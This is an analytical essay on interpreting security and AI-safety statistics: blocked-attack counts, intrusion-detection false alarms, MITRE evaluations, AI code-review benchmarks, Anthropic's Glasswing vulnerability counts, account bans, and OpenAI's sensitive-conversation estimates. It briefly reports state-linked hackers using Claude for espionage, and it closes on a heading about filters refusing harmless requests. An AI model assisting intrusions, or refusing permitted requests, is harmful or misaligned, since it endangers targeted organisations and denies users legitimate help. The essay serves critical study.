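
Password guessing is a simpler example. Suppose a criminal rents 200 hacked machines and has each of them try 50 common passwords on each of 30 accounts at one company. Every attempt fails. The company could truthfully report any of these totals:

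| What the company counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Login attempts refused | 300,000 |
| Machines involved | 200 |
| Accounts attacked | 30 |
| Campaigns | 1 |

Now the company starts shutting out each machine after ten failed attempts. The number of refused logins drops 99%, from 300,000 to 2,000, even though the accounts are safer.

A vendor's total is roughly the number of customers, times campaigns per customer, times blocks per campaign. With 1,000 customers, two campaigns each and 500 blocks per campaign, the total is one million. That doubles if attackers run twice as many campaigns, the vendor has twice as many customers, or looser rules match twice as much traffic. Looser rules may also catch harmless traffic, which is then counted as attacks. Cloudflare's 18.2 million was 208% more than a year earlier, but the company did not say how many customers it had gained or whether it had changed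 how it makes fingerprints. Attackers may have been three times as active. To show that, a vendor could publish blocks per customer and run last year's rules on a sample of this year's traffic.

Outsiders rarely see what a total like this contains. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed the logs of the security team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Between December 2020 and July 2022, an automatic system there blocked the senders behind 6.5 million alerts. About 2.5 million of the alerts (39%) had an innocent explanation, such as a security company's routine scan, so it would have been wrong to report 6.5 million blocked attacks. Of the other 3.9 million, 97% were scans by outsiders looking for a way in. The most persistent source, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had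 set up to test the blocking system.

The unit of counting was arbitrary here too. The monitoring software merged many scans by one sender into a single alert to keep the number of alerts down. When the researchers counted a separate alert for each target, the total rose from 14.4 million to 49.5 million.

### Axelsson's argument

Blocking works on traffic that software can reliably identify as hostile. For the rest, defenders use intrusion detection, in which software searches activity records for signs of a break-in and a person reads the alerts. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* showed in 2000 why so many of those alerts are false alarms.

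He imagined a small site with a few dozen computers that log 1,000,000 records a day. Two intrusions happen each day, and each leaves traces in ten records. So 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 1 in 50,000. Putting this into the precision formula from the first section gives:

| False positive rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | about 66% |
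| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 2% |

Missing 30% of the intrusions lowers precision by only eight points, while a false positive rate a hundred times higher brings it close to zero. If ten records make up one event, the site has 100,000 events a day. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the security officer gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he borrowed from studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He also repeated old advice that burglars should try to get past an alarm system during working hours, because guards used to false alarms may be lax about responding.

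In an earlier version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) doubted that any detector could reach a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and still catch more than half of the intrusions. Vendors now try to reach that rate in stages. If a first filter keeps all 20 intrusion records and discards 99.9% of the harmless ones, about 1,000 harmless records remain, and the base rate rises from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 51. A second filter with a false positive rate of 1%, which would be far too high for a filter used alone, then passes ten harmless records along with the 20 real ones, so the two filters together reach 1 in 100,000.

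Filtering in stages works only if the filters make different mistakes. If both rely on the same evidence, the second will often wrongly flag the same harmless records as the first. Each stage can also discard a real attack.

*AI Security 2026* (2026), a report by the security vendor Sophos, gives event and alert counts for such a system. In two weeks, it reduced 11.8 trillion events to 81,573 high or critical alerts, about one for every 145 million events. The report also quotes figures from Kaspersky, a rival whose service processed about 400,000 alerts in 2025 and escalated 39,000 for further investigation. These totals are more informative than a count of blocks, but neither set of figures includes the most useful number, which is how many of the remaining alerts were real attacks.

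### What share of alerts are real?

Precision depends heavily on which attacks count as "real". Axelsson assumed one or two attempted intrusions a day, but a network on today's internet faces attempts all the time, and nearly all of them fail. In the Illinois logs, precision varies by a factor of almost ten thousand depending on the definition.

| Alerts that count as correct | Number | Share of 14.4 million |
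|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks only | 1,114 | 0.008% |
| Successful and failed attacks | 3,949,759 | 27% |
| Those, plus "benign triggers" | 11,006,771 | 76% |

The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%.

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly reports something that turns out to be acceptable. For example, the software may warn about a weak encryption key on a machine that its owner has already taken off the public network and will soon retire. The 21 security practitioners interviewed for *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, attributed most of their supposed false positives to such alerts. A vendor can fairly call these alerts accurate, just as Los Angeles's cameras correctly read the plates of cars that were no longer stolen, but the alerts are still noise to the analyst who has to close them.

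Even the 1,114 alerts for successful attacks overstate how many attacks there were. In November 2021, someone got into one of the centre's servers through a database account that had no password. No alert came before or during the break-in. The first came when the captured server began scanning other machines, and there were 1,101 by the time an analyst cut it off about three and a half hours later. If the study counted these alerts in its total, all the other successful attacks in those 19 months produced only 13, or about one in every 1.1 million.

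The logs also give a rough idea of recall. Of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, Yang and colleagues found four that the network alerts could not have revealed, so recall was at most 64%. Eleven is a small sample, and the team had other tools besides these alerts. But the result shows that a system can produce 87,000 alerts a day, the average over the whole study, and still miss a substantial share of attacks.

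### Why 0.68% is not an error rate

Vendors sometimes publish their own figures for the share of cases that are real threats. SenseOn's *How to Evaluate an AI Security Vendor's Claims* (2026) reports that 0.68% of more than 30 million cases investigated over 12 months were confirmed threats, which is about 204,000 threats and 29.8 million other cases.

The system's false positive rate depends partly on how much harmless activity it correctly ignored, and SenseOn does not publish that total. The company rightly warns against calculating the rate by subtracting 0.68% from 100%, which would give 99.32%. Suppose each of the 30 million cases began with an alert. If the system had examined 30 billion harmless events, its false positive rate would be about 0.1%. If it had examined 30 trillion, the rate would be about 0.0001%. Both rates are compatible with the 0.68% figure. If the cases include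 activity that the system never flagged, then 0.68% isn't even the precision of its alerts.

SenseOn also reports that AI resolved 92.5% of incidents without passing them to a person, and cautions that this is not a measure of accuracy. Because only 0.68% of cases were real threats, software that closed every case as harmless would be right more than 99% of the time. If "incidents" and "cases" mean the same thing and the shares are steady over time, at most one in 11 of the cases that reached a person was a real threat (0.68 out of the remaining 7.5%).

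### The MITRE evaluations

A buyer who distrusts vendors' own figures can look at the evaluations run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation that maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. In each round, MITRE staff imitate known hacking groups step by step on a test network and record which steps each product detects or blocks. MITRE does not rank the products, and it describes the work as "purple-teaming", in which the mock attackers cooperate with the defenders.

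*MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, from the market research firm Forrester, describes the December 2025 round of evaluations. Eleven vendors took part, down from 19 the year before. Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne did not participate. MITRE imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group, in two detection scenarios. It also planned seven tests of whether products could stop an attack. One of the seven contained only harmless activity, so anything a product blocked in that test was a false positive.

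MITRE seems to have begun counting false positives only in its December 2024 round of evaluations. Without that count, a product that flagged everything could have scored perfectly. William Booth, who ran the evaluations, said that some vendors in that round had higher false positive rates than detection rates, according to CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations*.

After the 2025 round, CrowdStrike (2025) announced "100% detection, 100% protection, and zero false positives". Cybereason also claimed perfect scores with no false positives, but Forrester lists Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos as vendors whose products blocked harmless activity. Cybereason may have meant only the detection scenarios. Sophos claimed 100% detection of 90 "sub-steps" and explained in a footnote that this result came from the "Configuration Change" run.

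That footnote matters because a customer is unlikely to have time to change the settings during a real attack. Cynet complains in *Beware misleading claims about the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that vendors can adjust a product after it misses something and then try again, and that MITRE's website shows the improved results by default. Cynet is a competitor with its own score to promote, but anyone can check this by switching off a filter on the site.

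Even a perfect score on the first attempt would be weak evidence about false alarms in a live network. If the harmless test contained 100 actions, making no errors would rule out only false positive rates above about 3%, by the rule applied earlier to Sussex Police's perfect record. At Axelsson's small site, a 3% rate would mean 3,000 false alarms a day. To show that a product's false positive rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, MITRE would need about 300,000 harmless actions without a false alarm.

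The harmless actions would also have to be as hard to tell from attacks as those in real use. MITRE dropped one of its seven tests because an administrator's legitimate changes were too difficult to tell from an attacker's. That was reasonable for a test, but a customer's security team has to make this distinction every day.

For a buyer, the number of alerts may be more useful than the perfect scores. Forrester reports that CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced a handful per scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds. The products with fewer alerts did not necessarily detect less, because some vendors combine related alerts into one case. After the previous round, Forrester's *Go Beyond The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation To The True Cost Of Alert Volumes* introduced a tool for estimating the cost of using each product to detect the attacks.

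### Amazon's test of AI code review

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has tested how often AI models raise false alarms when they look for security flaws in code. AWS's *The state of AI for security* presents 9,695 scored samples, about half of them vulnerable. The others are safe: they look risky but contain something that stops an attack. For example, a web page may pass a visitor's input to a database, which is often dangerous, but prevent that input from running as a command.

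AWS tested 12 models with two prompts and published the false positive and miss rates for each. With a direct prompt, the models caught nearly every flaw but also flagged between 41% and 99% of the safe code. A second prompt required proof that an attacker could exploit the flaw, which had the same effect as raising the threshold for flagging code. For GPT-5.4, false positives fell from 81% to 10%, but misses rose from 1.5% to 34%. No model got both rates below 10%, which AWS considers the minimum for practical use.

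Less than half of ordinary code is vulnerable, so the last column below shows what precision would be if the error rates stayed the same but only 1 sample in 100 had a flaw.

| Model and prompt | False positive rate | Misses | Precision, half vulnerable | Precision, 1 in 100 vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct | 92.5% | 0.9% | 52% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, direct | 41.5% | 5.2% | 70% | 2.3% |
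| Claude Opus 5, proof | 24.9% | 16.8% | 77% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.4, proof | 10.1% | 33.6% | 87% | 6.2% |
| Imaginary model at AWS's minimum | 10% | 10% | 90% | 8.3% |

Even a model that just met AWS's standard would be wrong in 11 of every 12 warnings.

But the last column is probably too pessimistic, because the error rates would not stay the same on ordinary code. AWS kept only samples that the models found difficult, and most ordinary code looks much less suspicious. If only one in 20 safe pieces of ordinary code were as deceptive as the benchmark's, and the model never flagged the rest, GPT-5.4's false positive rate with the second prompt would drop to about 0.5%, and its precision would rise from 6% to 57%. We can't tell from the benchmark which precision figure is closer to the truth without running the models on a random sample of real code and checking what they flag.

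The test also gave each model one attempt with no tools. Commercial products usually work in several steps and may do better. However, AWS doubts that repetition helps much, because a model can confirm a flaw by exploiting it but has no similar way to confirm that code is safe.

The scored set also leaves out some of the hardest cases, because AWS removed samples when reviewers disagreed about whether they were safe. This keeps wrong labels out of the results, and a check of 100 random scored samples found no mislabeled ones. But when expert reviewers disagree about code, a model's warning about it would also be hard to judge, and a company that reviews its own software will have some code like this.

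## What does a count of software flaws found by AI show?

AWS could score its models because it knew in advance which samples were safe. When a model searches real software, nobody knows in advance where the flaws are, so each flaw it reports is unconfirmed until someone checks it. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched a large search of this kind called Project Glasswing. It gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools.

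On 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that its partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) of high or critical severity. The partners were searching their own software and presumably judged the results themselves. Anthropic gave no totals for suggestions checked, suggestions that were wrong, or flaws fixed. It gave slightly more detail for Cloudflare, which found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Cloudflare's team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic did not report the rate.

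By October the partners' total had reached 129,000 "verified" vulnerabilities, found between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The new total is about thirteen times the earlier one but, unlike the earlier one, it covers every level of severity. The high and critical ones came to about 33,000, including some from a separate scan by Anthropic. More organisations were also searching, since Anthropic had invited about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

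The 129,000 figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be "at least five times higher". That would require the partners who didn't answer to have found at least four times as many flaws as those who did, which is possible if few partners answered. But partners with a lot to report have more reason to answer, which was also a problem with Flock's survey of police departments.

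### From 6,202 candidates to 75 patches

Anthropic has been much more open about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. This scan is separate from the partners' work, but The Hacker News (2026) presented the scan's results as part of the partners' ten thousand.

By 22 May the model had produced 23,019 "candidates". Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as a distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis before triage. The model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity, and the table tracks those.

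| Stage, high or critical only | Total | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | The model |
| Assessed | 1,752 | Six outside security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases |
| Judged real | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) | The same reviewers |
| Judged real and high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) | The same reviewers |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | Maintainers or reviewers where possible, otherwise the model |
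| Patched | 75 | Maintainers, as far as Anthropic knew |

The 90.6% is a fairly good measure of precision because reviewers tried to reproduce each flaw, whereas ShotSpotter counts an alert as correct unless someone complains. The model was less reliable on severity, and rated nearly a third of the real flaws as more serious than they were.

The software's maintainers seem to be stricter still. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, looked at the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%.

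The last two rows of the table include flaws from outside the 1,094. Some maintainers had asked for reports without waiting for a review, so the 530 includes up to 175 flaws whose severity only the model had judged. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws.

Anthropic also projected that the scan would yield nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, or 62.4% of the 6,202 candidates. This assumes that the 4,450 unassessed candidates contain the same share of such flaws as the 1,752 that reviewers had assessed. Anthropic puts the most severe candidates first, so those 1,752 were not a random sample of the whole scan, and it does not say how it chose among the 6,202. If reviewers began with the most convincing candidates, the share will be lower among the rest. If it were 40%, the total would be about 2,900. Reviewers could estimate this share to within about seven percentage points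 by assessing 200 of the remaining candidates, drawn at random.

Even less is known about the other 16,817 candidates, which the model rated medium or low. Reviewers had assessed only about 150 of them.

### 629 patches or 217?

Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the scan, covering all severity levels. The table compares the 22 May version (Anthropic, 2026) with the 2 November version (Anthropic, 2026).

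| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share judged real has gone up, and a better model is only part of the reason. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that on 26 August the dashboard had 5,008 reviewed findings, of which 4,576 were judged real. By November the firms had reviewed 1,368 more findings, but the number judged real had grown by 1,433, which is impossible unless the earlier figures changed. The number of rejected findings fell from 432 to 367, so either the firms reversed some verdicts or Anthropic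 removed some rejected findings from the count. Anthropic's notes on the November update explain changes to three other totals but not to this one.

VulnCheck's criticism relies mostly on a second record, Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which has an entry for each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 7,349 entries, including 217 marked fixed, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. Garrity calls the 217 fixes "a staggering failure" and notes that Anthropic added only 15 of them in two months.

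But the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 to 629. Garrity pointed out in September that the two records disagreed, but used only the lower one in November. The ledger almost certainly omits some fixes. VulnCheck itself has traced 442 entries in CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, to Anthropic, which is twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. Perhaps the ledger lags because Anthropic holds back a flaw's details for some weeks after a patch. Anthropic should explain why the ledger and the dashboard differ, since an outsider can't tell which to use.

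VulnCheck also misreads the duplicates. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, but Garrity takes duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. Flaws that someone else already knew about go under "withdrawn", along with retracted ones.

The duplicates are still a problem, and arguably a larger one than VulnCheck suggests. VulnCheck divides the number of duplicates by all 37,966 candidates and gets 4.4%, but most candidates have never reached the ledger. Duplicates make up 22.5% of the 7,349 entries in the ledger. Anthropic says it had already reported many of these, so some maintainers presumably received more than one report of the same flaw.

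The numbers were reported less accurately as they spread. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes the 5,276 entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawals as validated, real vulnerabilities, but no outside firm had reviewed most of them.

### Why so few flaws are fixed

Human review is the first bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company lacks the people to validate what its models find. Between late August and early November, the models produced about 174 new candidate flaws a day, and the reviewing firms checked about 20. At that review rate, the existing backlog would take more than four years to clear.

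The maintainers are the second. Some have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to write patches, and a high or critical flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of the reports they received as of May, but 71% as of November, which suggests that many are falling behind. Companies that scan their own code don't have to wait for anyone else. Anthropic's business customers used one of its public models to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

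In May, Anthropic also argued that it was too early to expect many patches, because maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. This was reasonable then but explains much less now. By 2 November, the 1,596 reports from before the May update were all more than five months old. Even if every one of the 629 patches had been for those reports, about 60% of them would still be unpatched, unless many have since turned out to be duplicates. (Anthropic probably misses some patches, because maintainers don't always announce them.)

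An unpatched finding may be wrong, but it may also be a real flaw that the maintainer has not fixed yet, has decided not to fix, or has never heard about. About 87% of the November candidates had not reached any maintainer. Dividing patches by candidates, as VulnCheck does, counts every unpatched candidate as a failure. It would be fairer to take all the reports sent to maintainers in, say, June and count how many had been fixed, rejected or left unanswered by December.

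A patch doesn't prove that a finding was a vulnerability either, because maintainers also fix ordinary bugs.

### The 45 reports to cURL

The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, have published what they made of a whole batch of reports. In October they joined OSS Scanner, a free service through which Anthropic sends findings that no person has reviewed. On 5 November they received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, gives the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

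| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The precision is 11% if only vulnerabilities count as correct, and 91% if ordinary bugs do too. The second figure is close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, possibly because the dashboard's figure includes real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, such as those in code that isn't normally reachable.

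VulnCheck used an early, partial version of the cURL results to question the 94.2%. The comparison is unfair because the cURL reports had not gone through the review that the 94.2% measures. The model had also rated 44 of the 45 reports as low severity, so they can't be used to judge the flaws it considers critical. But 63% of the reports that maintainers had received by November came without outside review, so the 94.2% doesn't apply to most of the reports they receive.

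The one completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about, and someone had to understand the code well enough to notice. Stenberg spread the 45 reports over several days to soften the impact on the team, and complains that they were far too long. The maintainers usually had to work out the fix themselves, and 11 of the bugs were still open when he wrote. He considers the reports high-quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. The project volunteered for this and wants to hear about its bugs, but Stenberg says it may reconsider if the findings stay this trivial.

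### Flaws that outsiders cannot see

When Glasswing began, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, and the company described three of them. One was in a line of FFmpeg, a video program, that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. An example like this shows that the model can find flaws that other tools miss, but not how often it does. Garrity was surprised by how little evidence there was for the other flaws.

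Holding back the details is reasonable because publishing an unpatched flaw shows attackers where to look, and users need time to install a patch once it exists. As a compromise, Anthropic publishes a *hash* of each finding in the ledger, a short code computed from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that they have not changed. Hashes also stay in the ledger when Anthropic withdraws a finding, so it can't remove its mistakes unnoticed, but a hash does not show that the flaw is real.

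The argument for delay is also getting weaker. Anthropic says in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that different searchers increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw is unlikely to stay secret for 90 days. From January 2027, the company will allow 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 for others. It also admits that some serious flaws have passed the 90-day limit without being published, and it is giving the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

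The Glasswing partners could keep the flaws in their own software secret and still publish totals. Attackers would gain nothing from knowing how many candidates the partners had checked and rejected. Anthropic publishes such figures for open-source software.

### Better model or bigger search?

Even if every reported flaw were real, the count would not show how much the new model had contributed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The number recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just as Mythos Preview arrived.

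But spending on the search also rose. Anthropic (2026) had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing, and OpenAI had a programme of its own. A company that spends four times as much and finds 3.6 times as many flaws is finding slightly fewer flaws per dollar. Epoch AI therefore concludes that it is unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It sees clearer gains in writing attacks that exploit known flaws and in raising fewer false alarms. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of spending, someone would have to give an older model the same budget and code.

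The results for Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, come closest to such a comparison. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks early in 2026, 14 of them high-severity. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 for a single release, Firefox 150. This is more impressive than most of the counts above, because the people who know the code best thought all 271 were worth fixing. The older model had also already found some of the easier flaws. A twelvefold increase in a few months is hard to explain by effort alone, but without knowing how much computing and staff time went into each search, we can't say how much of the increase was due to the model.

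cURL's first encounter with Mythos Preview, in the spring, went very differently. The model reported five flaws, and the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Stenberg saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI suggests that the AI scanners cURL was already using had found everything that Mythos Preview could have. That may be so, but the code was not free of flaws. By November the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, including the five from OSS Scanner. Unless developers had introduced all five since the spring, Mythos Preview had missed some.

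Firefox and cURL differ in size and in how thoroughly people had already searched them for flaws, so neither result is a good forecast for other software. A company whose code has had little scrutiny should probably expect a result closer to Firefox's.

Someone else might have found the same flaws. Garrity lists 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE, a security startup, had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. Stenberg thinks other people with good AI tools would probably have reported the 45 cURL findings if Anthropic had not. If so, Anthropic's search brought those fixes forward by weeks or months, which matters a great deal if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw first. So far, VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. That could mean most were of little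 use to attackers, or that the patches came in time.

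## What do AI companies' own safety figures show?

AI companies publish counts of the accounts they ban, estimates of how common some worrying conversations are, test results for the filters that block dangerous requests, and assessments of the risks from their models. People outside a company can't check what it says about its own users and models the way a program's maintainers can check a reported flaw, though outside reviewers have recently examined some of the risk assessments.

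### 11.4 million banned accounts

Anthropic publishes enforcement totals every six months. The latest totals, in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), cover January to June 2026. The earlier rows below come from the January 2026 and August 2025 versions of that page and from its predecessor, *Platform Security* (2025). The appeal figures for late 2025 are as quoted by No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost their accounts.

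| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| Jan to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July to Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| Jan to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

The number of accounts Anthropic banned rose almost eightfold in six months. Anthropic doesn't give the total number of accounts, so readers can't tell whether misuse became much more common or the company gained a lot of users. A few operators may also have opened millions of fake accounts, or Anthropic may have lowered the threshold for a ban.

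The total also mixes different offences. Anthropic's help page lists "account creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons for a ban, so someone who signed up from a country where Claude isn't available counts the same as someone planning an attack. In August 2025 the enforcement page described bans only for breaking the Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. Since January 2026 it has also covered bans for breaking the terms of service and the policy on supported regions. Anthropic may have been counting the additional kinds of bans all along, but if it wasn't, the later totals are not comparable with the earlier ones.

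The appeal figures are more informative. Users were no more likely to appeal in 2026 than before, but their appeals were three times as likely to succeed. The simplest explanation is that a larger share of the bans was wrong. Reviewers may instead have become more lenient, or they may have worked through a backlog from 2025, since the page does not show when the overturned bans were issued.

Dividing 42,000 overturned bans by 11.4 million gives 0.37%, which looks like a low error rate. But like ShotSpotter's accuracy figure, it treats every ban as correct unless somebody complains and the company agrees. Many people with a good case will never appeal. They may open another account or switch to a competitor, and those who can no longer log in can't reach the appeal form. If a share *a* of wrongly banned users appeal, and reviewers accept a share *v* of those appeals, then

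wrongful bans = overturned bans / (*a* × *v*)

If half of them appeal and reviewers accept every valid case, there were 84,000 wrongful bans, or 0.7% of the total. If one in ten appeals and reviewers accept half of the valid cases, there were 840,000, or 7.4%. (Both figures assume that Anthropic overturned only bans that were wrong, and it may have forgiven a few users who did break the rules.)

*No AI Lockout* presents Anthropic's late 2025 figures, including 1.45 million bans and a 3.3% success rate for appeals, as evidence of the scale of lockouts. The number of bans does not show how many people lost an account unfairly, and either accurate bans or careless reviews could produce a low success rate. Anthropic could find out which explanation is right by having staff who had no part in the original decisions review a thousand randomly chosen bans, most of which nobody will have appealed.

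Anthropic gives more detail about its reports to NCMEC, the American centre that collects reports of child sexual abuse material. It sent 15,079 in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which detects copies of known images, and 2,018 from a classifier that assesses uncatalogued images. Another 193 concerned grooming and similar offences. These add up to 14,825, and the page has no explanation for the other 254. The breakdown is useful because a hash match is rarely wrong, while a classifier can mistake an innocent picture for abuse. The total of 11.4 million bans would be much easier to interpret if Anthropic broke it down in a similar way, by reason and detection method.

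### Operations disrupted

Companies also publish threat reports on how criminals and governments have tried to use their models. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. A network might consist of three accounts or three hundred. The count includes only operations that OpenAI found and chose to describe, so it could rise if the company hired more investigators or published more cases.

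"Disrupted" usually means the company closed the accounts. That may not stop the operation, because the people behind it can often move to another company's model or to one that runs on their own machines.

A report on a single operation can be more useful than the total. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic said that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. These figures provide a rough denominator for that campaign and evidence that some attacks succeeded before Anthropic intervened. They do not measure how many similar campaigns Anthropic missed.

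### 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users

OpenAI has published a few safety figures with a denominator. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder applied these shares to roughly 800 million weekly users, which gives 1.2 million people for suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 for psychosis or mania.

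Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages, a seventh of the share of users, presumably because most of what these people write that week is about something else. OpenAI's user and message figures for suicide also use different definitions, so their ratio is meaningless. The user figure, 0.15%, covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure, 0.05%, also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general.

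OpenAI calls these numbers initial estimates that may change materially. In a footnote it explains that catching a useful share of rare conversations means accepting some false positives, and compares this to testing for a rare disease. This matters a great deal for the totals. If the system has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, and the true share of users is *p*, then it flags a share *s* = *r*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*). Solving for the true share gives

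*p* = (*s* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

OpenAI did not publish *r* or *f*, or say whether it had corrected its estimates for them. If the 0.15% is the share of users that the system flagged, the true share could be quite different.

| Assumed recall | Assumed false positive rate | True share of users | Of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0.19% | 1.5 million |
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.5 million |
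| 50% | 0 | 0.30% | 2.4 million |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.8 million |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about two thirds of the flagged users would be false alarms. Even the lowest total, half a million people a week, is reason enough to take the problem seriously. But none of these totals measures whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse, which would require comparing users with similar people who do not use it.

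After updating GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 clinicians, OpenAI also published figures on how well the model responds in such conversations.

| | Fall in bad responses, real conversations | Acceptable responses, automated test | Fall in bad responses, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% before, 92% after | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% before, 91% after | 52% |
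| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% before, 97% after | 42% |

The clinicians compared the update with an older model, GPT-4o, while the automated test compared it with the previous version of GPT-5, so the columns aren't comparable. The first column also lacks a starting level, so a fall of 65% could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

In the automated test, the new model still failed in 9% of conversations about suicide, but this rate can't be used to estimate how many people receive a bad response each week. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations for the test and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It would therefore be wrong to multiply 9% by The Decoder's 1.2 million people and conclude that 108,000 people a week receive a bad response.

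The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about whether a response was acceptable. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since two people who each approved 70% of responses at random would agree 58% of the time. The 92% score therefore depends partly on whose judgement the automated grader imitates. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the disagreement, because the 92% would look much more reliable without it.

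OpenAI also says that future measurements may not be comparable with these, because its definitions and tools will change. If it announces a lower share next year, it should apply the old method to the new conversations as well, so readers can tell an improvement from a change of method.

### How many harmless requests does a filter refuse?

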